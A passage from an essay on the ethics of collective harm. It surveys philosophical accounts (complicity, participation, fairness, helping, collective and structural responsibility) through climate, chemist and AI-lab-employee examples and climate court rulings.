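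The point about the circle is good, but an arms dealer may never have chosen to be stubborn, because it may never have occurred to her to stop. Finding a mistake in her past also doesn't settle whether she should make the next sale. Pinkert's practical advice is more convincing than the theory. George loses little by asking other chemists whether they would turn the job down, even if the zealous rival laughs at him.

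Joint refusals can fail if they cover too few people. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The employees had stopped their colleagues from replacing them, but they couldn't stop other companies, including Palantir, from carrying on with the programme in Google's place.

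### Staff at AI companies

People who build the most advanced AI systems now face a version of George's choice. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton describes former colleagues at the AI company Anthropic who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race between companies and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

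In the October letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits to years of "motivated reasoning", including the belief that others would fix any serious dangers in time. Bengio grants that employees have "real reasons to continue", since they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough. Each American company claims that it must win because only it will use the technology responsibly, and all of them cite competition from China. Bengio rejects these arguments because no company, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely.

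This answers people who say their replacements would be worse, but it doesn't show that nobody will replace them. If every company is equally unprepared, one resignation may change very little, unless the person does something more useful afterwards. Bengio offers an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, though that also gives him an interest in recruiting people who leave. Benton left for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems.

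Some people who share these fears have stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon's warning and said the company had no plan yet. Staying may well be right for a safety researcher, because much of her work reduces the danger. But she should use the same standard to judge how replaceable she is in the helpful and harmful parts of her work. Suppose her safety work prevents 10 units of harm and her help in getting models released adds 6. If a successor would do 90 per cent of both, her leaving would add 1 unit of harm through lost safety work and remove 0.6 through reduced help with releases, so the choice is fairly close. If she assumes that anybody could do the harmful part and nobody else could do the good part, her leaving would add 10 units and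 remove none. That assumption may be true of a few people, but almost anyone in her position would like to believe it.

Employees have also tried acting together. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason is close to Pinkert's advice to let others know you would cooperate.

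Pinkert's contract would require more of the signatories. Nobody who signed the statement promised to stop any work, even if everyone else did, so a researcher at one company still can't tell what her counterparts elsewhere would do. Benton says that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability. Employees may not have long to organise a joint refusal that would make a difference. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that succeeds could use software to replace a researcher who walks out.

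## Can a contribution be wrong if it changes nothing?

A researcher who resigns from an AI company may know that she will soon be replaced. She may still think she was right to leave because she didn't want to be part of what the company was doing. The commuter could give the same reason for not driving. Neither claims to have prevented anything. Philosophers who take this answer seriously reject premise 4 of the inefficacy argument, the claim that a harm gives someone a reason to refrain only if refraining would help prevent it.

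### Being part of it

Christopher Kutz gave the best-known defence of this answer in the book *Complicity* (2000). It depends on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something people are doing together. A child who fetches a bucket of water to wet the sand for a sandcastle is helping to build it, but she isn't if she fetches the water to pour over her brother. Someone who takes part is an "inclusive" author of what the group does, and can say "we did it" even if the result would have been the same without them. Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part but hardly any made a difference to the firestorm. On Kutz's view, they are still accountable for what they did together.

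But a person can be accountable without having done anything wrong. Kutz imagines two friends having a picnic. While one gets the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The friend at the car has done nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he owes the gardener some response, because it was his picnic too. An airman is in a worse position because he can foresee the harm. But in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why being an author of a harm should make a person's act wrong if the act made no difference, rather than just meaning that the person owes an apology.

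One might refuse to take part in order to avoid being accountable. Olle Torpman argues in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024) that avoiding responsibility for a harm can be a moral reason. Nefsky thinks this is the wrong kind of reason, because it concerns what happens to the person who acts rather than to the victims.

Kutz's account is also hard to apply to the commuter, because motorists don't drive in order to do their part in a joint project. But someone who leaves her car at home for the sake of the climate does join such a project. Nefsky suggests that Kutz could therefore explain why the commuter has a reason to stop driving, even if driving doesn't make her complicit.

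### Nefsky's dilemma

Suppose that one of the people with a pint in Drops of Water asks why she should pour it into the cart, and somebody answers that she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst. But she was asking whether her pint does anything to relieve it. If it doesn't, it is unclear why pouring it counts as doing her part. Nefsky calls this the *superfluity problem*. The proposed reason works only if we already assume that the act is useful.

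Kutz sometimes suggests that people can take part by expressing solidarity, whatever their act achieves. But the woman could express solidarity just as well by keeping her water and holding up a banner. If all ten thousand people did that, the men would get nothing to drink. The *disconnect problem* is that a reason to express solidarity need not be a reason to do the kind of thing that would prevent the harm if enough people did it.

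Nefsky argues that any view faces one of these problems if it accepts that the individual act is useless and looks for a reason elsewhere. Complicity and fairness may still matter, but only after we have shown that a single contribution can do some good.

### A quarter in the vending machine

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, tried to avoid both problems by making it much easier to count as a participant. They distinguish the outcome that matters morally, such as thirst or floods, from what people directly add to, such as the water in the cart or the carbon dioxide in the air. On their view, a person participates in a group that causes an outcome if two conditions hold:

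1. Her act adds to the underlying quantity.
2. That quantity causes the outcome because enough other people add to it.

On one view, a person has a reason to join a group if it benefits others, and a reason to stay out if it harms them. Her intentions don't matter, so the view applies to a commuter, whose car certainly adds carbon dioxide to the air.

Nefsky tests this view on a case where a contribution is clearly useless. Two starving hikers with no money reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Three passers-by want to help. A has a $5 note, B has a $10 note and C has only a quarter.

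| Who else pays | Bars without C's quarter | Bars with C's quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

C's quarter never buys any food. But if A and B pay, C adds to the money that feeds the hikers, so simple participation implies that C has a moral reason to put the quarter in. Nefsky finds this implausible and compares it to asking to hold the granola bars for a moment before someone else hands them over.

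The same thing happens with harmful groups. Two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a bystander jumps in to save him. Her body raises the water very slightly, though not enough to affect him. Because she has added to the quantity that is drowning him, simple participation implies that she had a reason to stay on the bank. Her reason to save him would be much stronger, but it seems absurd that the tiny rise should count against the rescue at all. Nefsky suspects that when simple participation sounds right about the commuter or the pints, we are implicitly assuming that such contributions do have some effect.

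Wieland and van Oeveren also held that participation has no degrees, so a person who adds one drop participates as fully as one who adds a pint. If all ten thousand people gave one drop, each thirsty man would receive one drop.

In *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland later argued that these reasons do vary in strength. Wieland's example is a party during the coronavirus pandemic. The reason to stay away is stronger the more people are already going and the more likely the virus is to spread among everyone. Nefsky objects that this gets the strength of the reasons backwards in the pints case. Suppose a reliable machine will top up the cart after everyone has had a chance to pour. The men are then certain to be relieved, so by Wieland's reasoning the reason to pour is strongest when nobody needs to.

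Wieland's view may do better with George the chemist. Nefsky thinks the question of why George should stay out of research that will happen anyway is different from the question of why people should do things that could prevent a harm if enough of them did them. We may need different answers for each.

Van Oeveren and Wieland (2024), in *Participation and Collective Harm*, propose a new account of who belongs to a harmful group. They say it solves several problems for views based on participation and also allows a more precise version of the rival view, that people should help bring about better outcomes. If the account serves both views, the views may have more in common than the dispute suggests.

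### Taking more than one's share

If we divided the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions equally, each person would get about 4.5 tonnes, less than a third of what the average American emits. People who emit less could reasonably complain that this gap is unfair even if they can't trace any flood to a particular American, because their complaint is about how much people take and give up compared with each other.

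Cullity (2023) argues in *Participatory Moral Reasons* that when other people are doing something worthwhile together, someone in the same position has a reason to join in on the same terms. If most visitors to a beach take their litter home, they can ask those who leave theirs why they don't do the same. Cullity describes such reasons as "reasons of fairness, not difference-making".

These reasons depend on a joint effort that has already started. The people taking part must each intend to contribute to an end that none of them achieves alone, though they may be strangers who never agreed on anything. If nobody else at the beach takes their litter home, a visitor who does may set a good example, but she wouldn't treat anyone unfairly by leaving hers behind.

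Fairness can explain what is wrong with driving when everyone else has switched to the bus and emissions have fallen to a safe level. The commuter's trips would do no noticeable harm, but she would enjoy a safe climate that others had given up their cars to protect.

Nefsky argues that fairness faces the same dilemma. If ten people are carrying a piano upstairs and an eleventh has room only to rest one finger on the lid, they can't accuse him of unfairness for standing aside, because his finger wouldn't lighten the load. If fairness required only that he bear a similar burden, he could carry a sack of bricks up the stairs, which would make their burdens more equal but wouldn't help move the piano.

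The commuter is in a weaker position than the eleventh man because she benefits from what the others give up. Metro passengers can reasonably resent someone who doesn't pay, whether or not one fare makes a difference to the system. But their complaint still depends partly on fares being useful. Passengers owe fares because fares together pay for the trains, and burning the same amount of money wouldn't settle the debt. In Drops of Water, someone who keeps her pint gains nothing from the others' generosity. They can complain only that she doesn't care about the men or is leaving the work to others, and she can still answer that her pint would not help the men.

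### Integrity and virtue

Suppose a woman campaigns for her country to cut its emissions but takes long drives for fun. Marion Hourdequin argued in 2010 that integrity requires people like her to accept some personal obligation too. Hormio explains in another paper in the same collection that Hourdequin sees people as hypocrites if they accept a collective obligation but do nothing towards it themselves. Human psychology does not let people sharply separate their political commitments from their private ones.

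This gives the campaigner a good reason to change her habits, but it gives none to a neighbour who thinks climate policy is a waste of money, because he can drive all day without being inconsistent. The campaigner could also become consistent by giving up her campaign, and we need to know why that would be the wrong way to do it.

Jamieson argued in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists* (2007) that people should cultivate green habits and keep to them whatever others do. If everyone waits to see how much their neighbours cut their emissions, they can all excuse themselves and standards will fall. Jamieson therefore recommends traits such as temperance, humility and a willingness to cooperate, even to people who care only about good results. Ronald Sandler argued similarly in 2010 that theories of character deal with contributions that seem inconsequential better than theories centred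 on single acts do.

Jamieson has a partial answer to Nefsky because the habits are meant to do some good. A lifetime of temperate habits can prevent an appreciable expected harm even if skipping one drive can't. It is harder to say what a driver's vice is if we criticise her character without appealing to any harm. C isn't callous for keeping a quarter that cannot feed anyone, and neither would a driver be if she had good grounds for thinking that her trip was equally irrelevant to the climate. We might call her self-indulgent, but we might say the same of someone who buys expensive watches, which emit very little.

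### Looking at patterns instead of single acts

Hormio also starts from integrity, but thinks philosophers focus too much on single choices. She imagines a village whose 100 residents are each supposed to donate a cup of rice to a weekly risotto that helps feed poorer villages nearby. A cup contains about 5,000 grains, so the full pot has 500,000. If one resident gives nothing, the pot still has 495,000, and everyone gets enough to eat.

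Hormio accepts that a resident may have no reason to give her cup on a particular evening, but answers the disconnect problem by looking at whether she usually gives. A symbolic act can sometimes replace a contribution, but not always. The resident has done nothing wrong if she sings about the virtues of donating rice one week and brings her cup most other weeks, but if she sings every week and never brings any rice, she is failing to live by values she claims to hold.

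Hormio worries about what such a pattern does to the resident herself, because people who ignore what they do together with others can become numb to it. In another of Hormio's examples, islanders know that a device under their wells will explode if too many of them pump more than a safe amount of water. An islander who regularly exceeds her limit is getting used to belonging to a set of people who could blow up the island, even if too few others join her this year to set off the device. Hormio is addressing people who already care about others or about nature, and does not try to persuade those who don't.

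This approach explains why most people would criticise Ms Lavish's drive but not Ms Green's, even though both drives emit the same amount. Ms Green's trip is an exception in a careful life, while Ms Lavish's is typical of how she lives.

But a pattern of acts can make as little difference as a single act. If one resident gives no rice for a year, the village is one cup short on 52 evenings, and nobody goes hungry on any of them. Emissions are different because what a person emits this year adds to what she emitted last year. Hormio herself thinks climate change is not the best example of the problem, since an individual's emissions could do harm on countless occasions during the centuries they stay in the air.

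### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject premise 3, the assumption that an act cannot help to prevent a harm unless it makes a difference or has an appreciable chance of making one. In a blog post in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a woman voting for Hillary Clinton. The voter feels she is making some progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't expect her vote to decide the election. If pressed, she may say that voting is her duty or a way of expressing support. Nefsky thinks the voter's original feeling was right.

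Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the conditions of Nefsky's account. Suppose an act is of a kind that could be part of what causes some outcome. It could help to bring the outcome about if, when the person acts:

1. The outcome may occur.
2. The outcome may fail to occur.
3. If it fails, this may be at least partly because there were too few acts of that kind.

A driver parks at a meter that somebody has already paid until six o'clock, after which parking is free. She adds more money anyway. A police officer later sees that the meter shows a time after six and doesn't give her a ticket. Her money was part of the reason she got no ticket, but it didn't help, because she was never at risk of a ticket for not paying enough.

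In Drops of Water, a woman deciding whether to pour doesn't know how many others will. The men's suffering may or may not be relieved, and if it isn't, the reason may be that too few people poured. All three conditions therefore hold, and her pint could help even if no single pint makes a difference. If a machine were certain to fill the cart, the men's relief would also be certain, and she would have no reason of this kind to pour.

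The account explains why uncertainty matters so much to what we should do. It doesn't apply once enough people have poured to settle the outcome, so the last person with a pint may have no reason to help. If she should still pour, the reason would have to be fairness.

### Objections to the helping account

Fanciullo replaces the other people with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and is as likely to relieve the men as the other people were. It seems pointless for the woman to add her own pint, because the men's relief depends on the machine. But the men may stay thirsty because there is too little water, so she seems to have the same reason to pour as before.

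Nefsky could reply that the third condition is about *acts*, and that a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each of which may release one pint. The woman's pint would play exactly the same causal role as it would among 9,999 people, but this reply implies that she would have no reason to pour it, even if everyone else on Earth were dying of thirst in the desert.

Suppose the other people don't intend to give up their water, but are standing on a slippery floor and may accidentally throw it into the cart. Accidentally adding water might count as an act, so Nefsky's account seems to give the woman a reason to pour. Fanciullo finds it odd that she should have a reason when the other pints may come from people slipping, but not when they may come from machines. Fanciullo tentatively suggests that the woman's reason depends on whether the others would be willing to contribute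 if enough people did.

Nefsky could instead count any separate pint, whatever its source. This would treat 9,999 machines like 9,999 people, and might still exclude the single large machine. But a thirsty man would hardly care whether the missing water should have come from one source or thousands.

It is also unclear which acts count as the same kind. If the relevant kind is "pouring in a full pint", it excludes pouring in nine-tenths of a pint, which seems too strict. If it is "pouring in water", a single drop counts. The disconnect problem then threatens Nefsky's own view, because ten thousand single drops would barely relieve the men's thirst. The vending machine case raises a similar difficulty. The hikers may go hungry because too few people put in money, and C's quarter is money. Nefsky can answer that the quarter buys nothing and so cannot be part of what causes the hikers to get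 food, but some people will say the same about the pint.

The account can largely avoid this problem if larger contributions give people stronger reasons. A pint would then give the woman a much stronger reason than a drop. But small contributions would give people only weak reasons, which become weaker still when the outcome depends mainly on other things. Governments could end factory farming by law, and farms that lose some customers may find others abroad. A shopper's reason to avoid chicken may then be too weak to outweigh a small pleasure, which is one of Nefsky's own complaints about expected harm.

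The voter's case doesn't show that helping gives us a reason separate from expected harm either. When an election is close enough to be open, one vote usually has a small chance of deciding it, so we can't easily tell whether her reason to vote comes from helping or from that chance. We could distinguish the two most clearly in a case where no single contribution could ever be decisive, as Nefsky believes may be true in Drops of Water.

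### How much can these reasons ask of us?

A reason to take the bus is not yet a duty to take it. Cullity gives the most detailed account of when one becomes the other. Someone who doesn't want to join a worthwhile effort should imagine that everybody had the same excuse. Her excuse is good enough if it passes any of these tests:

- The effort would no longer be worthwhile if everyone had her excuse. A visitor may leave her litter on the beach to deal with an emergency, because if everyone had an emergency, they should all leave their litter.
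- The effort is worthwhile for moral reasons, but would be optional if everyone had her excuse. An injured woman can skip a demonstration that would cause her a lot of discomfort, because people wouldn't have to hold it if it caused everyone as much.
- People would be better off if nobody recognised demands of this type. If a stranger mows her lawn without asking and sends a bill, she doesn't have to pay it, even if some of her neighbours do.

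Suppose the bus takes the commuter ten minutes longer than driving. If every motorist faced the same delay, cutting emissions would still be worthwhile and plausibly still a duty, so ten minutes is not a good enough excuse. If the bus takes two hours and she has a sick child at home, she does have a good enough excuse to drive, because we wouldn't require people in general to make such a sacrifice.

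The other views are less demanding or less definite:

| View | What it gives the commuter | How it compares with ordinary costs |
|---|---|---|
| Kutz's complicity | A possible reason to join efforts to protect the climate, but no clear duty to stop driving | More demanding about knowingly joining an organised wrong than about driving |
| Simple participation | A reason | Unclear, since a tiny contribution counts as much as a large one |
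| Fairness | A reason, and a duty if she has no good excuse | Outweighs mere convenience but not serious hardship |
| Integrity | Some obligation, if she accepts the collective one | Leaves room for exceptions |
| Virtue | Mainly an ideal of character | Counts against wasteful habits more clearly than against one trip |
| Patterns | A reason concerning her usual behaviour | An inconvenience can excuse one trip more easily than a habit |
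| Helping | A reason | May be too weak to outweigh convenience on a single trip |

Fairness gives the commuter the clearest duty, but only when there is a worthwhile joint effort for her to join. Cullity says such an effort must have a good enough chance of achieving its aim. A few people cutting their emissions might achieve a modest aim, but they have little chance of making the climate safe. The duty is therefore easier to establish the more people are already doing their share.

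## Can people who never organised share a responsibility?

Fairness can require the commuter to join a worthwhile effort, but only once other people have started one. In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether people can also be to blame for not starting one. In her best-known example, one passenger in a subway car attacks another while several strangers look on. Together they could easily stop him, and any reasonable person could see that they should. Held thinks they would be responsible if they did nothing, even though they had never met and had no leader.

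Sometimes the right action is less obvious. Held also imagines three strangers who find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They can't agree on how to free him, and he dies while they argue. We can hardly blame them for not using the best method if they had no way of knowing which it was, but Held thinks we can still blame them for failing to find some way to decide.

Held believed that when a random collection of people is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible, though perhaps in different proportions. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, tests this with a case in which an attacker is stronger than any one passenger, though any two could stop him. One passenger calls the police and begs the others to help her, but they all look away. The passengers, including her, have failed to act together, but she has done nothing wrong, so a group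 can fail without every member deserving blame.

A group's failure also shouldn't make everyone on Earth guilty. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, describes someone dying under a girder that any two people could have lifted to save them. That includes pairs who knew nothing about the accident, but we blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't. Petersson concludes that a group deserves blame only if something in its members' attitudes connects them to what they failed to do together.

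Passengers in a subway car can make this connection with a glance, because each can see that the others have noticed the attack. The world's motorists know from the news that millions of others drive, but they don't know who else would be willing to stop driving, so their inaction is harder to describe as something they did together.

### Responsible together for a harm

Motorists differ from Held's passengers in another way, because they help to cause the harm. Elizabeth Cripps starts from this in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). On her view, people who never organised and never meant any harm are "weakly collectively" responsible for a serious harm if they meet three conditions:

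1. Their acts together caused the harm, and they knew or should have foreseen that this would happen.
2. They knew or should have foreseen that enough other people were in the same position for their combined acts to do the harm.
3. They could have acted differently without making a sacrifice comparable to the harm.

"Weakly" describes how loosely the group holds together, not how serious its responsibility is.

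Hormio discusses one of Cripps's examples, in which children are playing under a footbridge. A sign says that the bridge can hold four people of 70 kilograms each, or 280 kilograms in total. Four people step onto it, three of them carrying 15-kilogram rucksacks, and it collapses onto the children. If each person weighs 65 kilograms, two rucksacks would have brought the total to 290, enough to break the bridge, and the third brought it to 305. So each of the three can truthfully say that the bridge would have collapsed without her rucksack. Cripps holds all three responsible, because they knew the limit and could see what the others were carrying.

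Cripps calls the corresponding group for climate change the Polluters. It includes anyone who emits more than the amount everyone could emit without worsening climate change, if she could avoid the excess without losing something fundamental, such as her health. Since warming stops only near net zero, that amount is now very small and most people exceed it. The main difference between a commuter with a good bus service and a farmer who needs a diesel pump is that the commuter could easily emit less.

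Hormio objects that people on a footbridge meet by chance, whereas commuters drive day after day on roads their governments built, to workplaces that buses may not reach. The people on the bridge could have solved their problem by stopping at the edge, but motorists also need to change the arrangements that keep them driving. This is a good objection to using the bridge as a guide to what people should do, but it doesn't show that Cripps's three conditions are wrong.

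### Letting go of the strap

Cripps concludes that the Polluters ought to organise, and that each person's main duty is to promote collective action. Cutting her own emissions can be part of this, but it isn't her first duty. In 2024, Adriana Placani accepted most of Cripps's account but argued that it leads to the opposite conclusion.

Placani imagines ten strangers holding the straps in a subway car. Unknown to them, the straps are connected to a rope around an innocent person's neck, and their combined weight is slowly tightening it. No one passenger's weight makes a noticeable difference. When the passengers realise what is happening, it seems obvious that they should let go if they can. Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers. The group is only its members, so nobody else can stop what they are doing. Each member should therefore leave the group, which in the case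 of climate change means giving up emissions she doesn't need for a decent life.

Placani also uses one of Cripps's own examples against her. Cripps compares us to bystanders below a broken dam, who would save more people by repairing the dam together than by pulling out victims one at a time. Placani replies that we are more like people tearing pieces off the dam, who should first of all stop doing so.

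The strap case is persuasive partly because the passengers give up very little by letting go and everyone finds out at once. If nine passengers keep holding on, the tenth might not save the victim by letting go. Placani answers that that passenger should stop being part of what harms him, which brings back the earlier problem of whether complicity matters when an act changes nothing. Suppose one passenger can reach the emergency brake only by holding on to her strap. If the others won't let go, she should hold on and pull the brake. Stopping one's own contribution is therefore not always the most urgent duty. But few people need to keep driving in order to campaign for better buses, so the commuter usually can't use this as an excuse.

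### Whose duty is it?

The Polluters have no way of deciding anything, so it is puzzling to say that they ought to organise. Stephanie Collins avoids this problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). When only an organised group could do what morality requires and no such group exists, Collins argues that individuals have *collectivisation duties*, or duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

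Collins later sorted groups into three kinds in the book *Group Duties*, as Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of the same name. A *collective*, such as a state or some friends planning an outing, has a way of making decisions. The members of a *coalition*, such as people around the world who want to cut emissions, share a goal and are willing to work together, but they have no way of deciding as a group. Any other set of people, such as those walking down a street, is a *combination*. Collins thinks that only collectives can have duties as groups, and that members of the other two kinds have individual duties to respond to one another in ways that help produce the needed result.

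In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2020) objects that Collins's account lets a group change from one kind to another too easily. When a friend fell off her horse on a trail ride, Schwenkenbecher looked after her and called an ambulance while another rider held the horses. Collins's account implies that the two helpers had a duty as a group if one of them said "You take care of the horses", but only individual duties if they divided the work by exchanging glances. Schwenkenbecher doubts that a few words could matter so much. On her own account, people have a duty together when each has reason to think that acting together is the best option and reason to take steps towards it.

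This works better for two riders than for a billion motorists, who have little idea what the others will do. *Distributing Collective Obligation* suggests that someone can be excused from doing her part only if she reasonably doubts that others will do theirs and is ready to act if they do. A motorist could meet this standard without giving up her car today, but not if she would keep driving whatever everyone else did.

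Hormio denies that unorganised groups can have duties, and criticises an argument by Bill Wringe in which two people share an office with a roof that may soon fall on passers-by. One understands roofs and the other can use email, but neither can do both, so they can send a useful warning only together. If they swapped skills, each would have a different task, but the pair would still have to send the warning. Wringe concludes that the pair's duty is more basic than the individual ones. Hormio replies that if neither had any relevant skills, there would be no duty to send the warning. But this shows only that the pair's duty depends on what its members can do, not that it depends on their already having duties. The two office workers should do the same things whoever is right.

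### What can we expect people to do?

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, compares rules for preventing such harms, assuming that some people will break them. In one example, 90 people release chemicals into a lake. Twenty release chemical A, 30 release B and 40 release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but all three together produce a gas that kills six people.

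One of Derek Parfit's principles would require only the 20 people who release A to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. Kahn thinks this may be unfair to them. The principle is also unreliable, because one person ignoring it is enough to cause the deaths. Kahn prefers a rule based on Nefsky's account of helping, which would require all 90 people to stop.

Suppose each person has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 people in the smallest group obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the rule applies to everybody, it prevents the deaths whenever at least one of the three groups obeys completely. The chance of that is

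1 − (1 − 0.95²⁰)(1 − 0.95³⁰)(1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 56 per cent.

The wider rule is better but still fails almost half the time. If a government enforced it and raised each person's chance of obeying to 99 per cent, the rule would work about 98 per cent of the time.

Kahn therefore thinks people's main duty is to help set up and maintain institutions that prevent the harm. A government can also choose one rule when several would work, and share the burdens more fairly. But new institutions may take years. In the meantime, Kahn thinks people should avoid contributing to the harm if it is serious and close, and if holding back could still help prevent it. Kahn allows exceptions, for example for disabled people who need to drive into a city centre.

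### What should the commuter do on Monday?

Suppose the commuter accepts that affluent people together ought to reduce emissions, and her town council will vote in June on whether to pay for more frequent buses. *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps, 2020) proposes that each person should act with others who are willing, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice, and describes four steps for working out how.

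1. *Work out what the willing people should do between them.* A residents' group is campaigning for the buses, but a cycling club wants the same money for bike lanes. They may both lose if they fight each other.
2. *Work out where she fits in.* She is an accountant with a small child and two free hours a week. She could check the council's costings, which most of the other volunteers couldn't do.
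3. *Allow for what the others are likely to get wrong.* Most of them enjoy handing out leaflets, and nobody has read the budget. She should read it even if she would rather hand out leaflets.
4. *Be ready to change plans.* If the council approves the buses early, she should find something else to do.

So on Monday she writes to the residents' group, offers to go through the costings and asks whether anyone has talked to the cyclists. If the bus takes only ten minutes longer than driving, she also takes it to work. Cripps thinks people are more likely to copy green habits that look undemanding or enjoyable.

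Cripps tentatively limits what we can ask of her to sacrifices that don't seriously interfere with a central human interest. Breaking a leg or spending weeks away from her young child would be too much. Two hours a week is well below that limit.

This plan is easy to make in a small town, but working out how people around the world should divide up their efforts is much harder. Cripps admits that gathering the information might alone take all the effort we can reasonably ask of someone, and suggests relying on existing groups for some of the research. Willing people also disagree about what to protect. For example, Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds supports climate action but opposes most tidal barrages because they damage wildlife.

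### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young developed another account of shared responsibility by studying the clothing industry. Suppose a woman sews shirts for 14 hours a day in a factory with locked exits. We can blame the factory's owner, who has broken the law. But the brand that buys the shirts and its rivals all demand low prices and fast delivery, and shoppers expect cheap clothes. Young calls the result a *structural injustice*, because many people put the woman in a vulnerable position while mostly following accepted rules.

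In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death, Young contrasts two models of responsibility. On the *liability model*, we look for the culprit and usually excuse everyone else. On her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This doesn't mean that they are all to blame. Their responsibility is forward-looking, and they can meet it only by acting with others.

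To decide what to do, people should consider their power over the process, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their collective ability, which means their access to groups that can already act together. Here is how these might apply to three people connected with the same brand:

| | Student who buys the clothes | Employee who places the factory orders | Chief executive |
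|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Very little alone | Some, since she negotiates deadlines | A great deal, since she can change prices and suppliers |
| Privilege | Cheap clothes | A steady salary | High pay that depends on profits |
| Interest in change | Slight | Mixed, since safer orders might cost her a bonus | Weak, unless a scandal threatens the company |
| Collective ability | A student union that can put pressure on the university | Colleagues and perhaps a trade union | Contacts with other companies in the industry |

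The student can do most through her union. In the late 1990s, American students pressed their universities to set standards for factories that made clothes with university logos. The employee could report orders that no factory can fill without illegal overtime, preferably with colleagues so that the company can't easily punish her. The executive can change the brand's orders. If she fears that a rival will undercut her, she can push for rules that bind them both. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, more than 200 brands signed a legally binding safety agreement with trade unions.

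Young thinks the woman who sews the shirts shares the responsibility, because she has a strong interest in change and may be able to join a union. Young means only that the others should not try to solve the problem without her. She does not mean that the woman is to blame, which would be a cruel claim.

The four considerations help people see where to start, but not how much is enough. They can also conflict, as when those with the strongest interest in change have the least power. It is also unclear why taking part in an unjust process should make an innocent person responsible for changing it. Kahn's *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* answers that people who are likely to contribute to an injustice in future have a duty now to prevent that contribution.

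Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected to separating responsibility from blame. Nussbaum thinks that if the employee ought to report the impossible orders in January and still hasn't by December, we should be able to say she is guilty of failing to do so. Otherwise people can neglect their responsibilities for ever, because their duty always lies in the future.

Young would allow us to criticise the employee, but thought that blame makes people defensive and distracts them from working together. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it doesn't show that the employee is innocent. Nussbaum's objection is convincing as long as we blame people only for what they themselves left undone. If the employee reports the orders and her managers ignore her, she is like Schmid's passenger who asked for help and got none. Kahn notes a similar worry, that Young's account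 could lead us to judge a person by results she can't achieve without others' cooperation.

### "Our share is too small" in court

Governments and companies have tried the commuter's excuse in court, with little success. The Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Netherlands to make it cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The government argued that cutting Dutch emissions would make little difference because they were a tiny part of the world's total. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence and upheld an order to make the cuts, relying on the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that each country is responsible for its own part, since a country could otherwise escape its duty by pointing to other countries. The court added that "no reduction is negligible", because every cut leaves more room in the remaining carbon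 budget.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay just under half a per cent of the cost of protecting it, to match the company's estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed his claim because it considered the risk too low. Experts had put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent. But the court held that German property law could in principle require a large emitter to pay for such protection, even when the house is in Peru and many others have contributed to the danger.

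In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. The judges said that tracing climate damage to one state is harder than tracing local pollution, but not impossible. A state that suffers damage can hold another state responsible for breaking its duties even if several others have broken theirs. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they influence other courts.

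These rulings don't transfer directly to the commuter. States and companies are organised bodies, unlike the world's motorists. Their shares of emissions are also much larger than a commuter's. The Netherlands emits roughly as much carbon dioxide in a year as ten million average Americans. Above all, the courts were applying existing legal duties. The International Court of Justice said a state acts wrongly by breaking its obligations, not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. No treaty or court has given the commuter a share of the world's emissions cuts.

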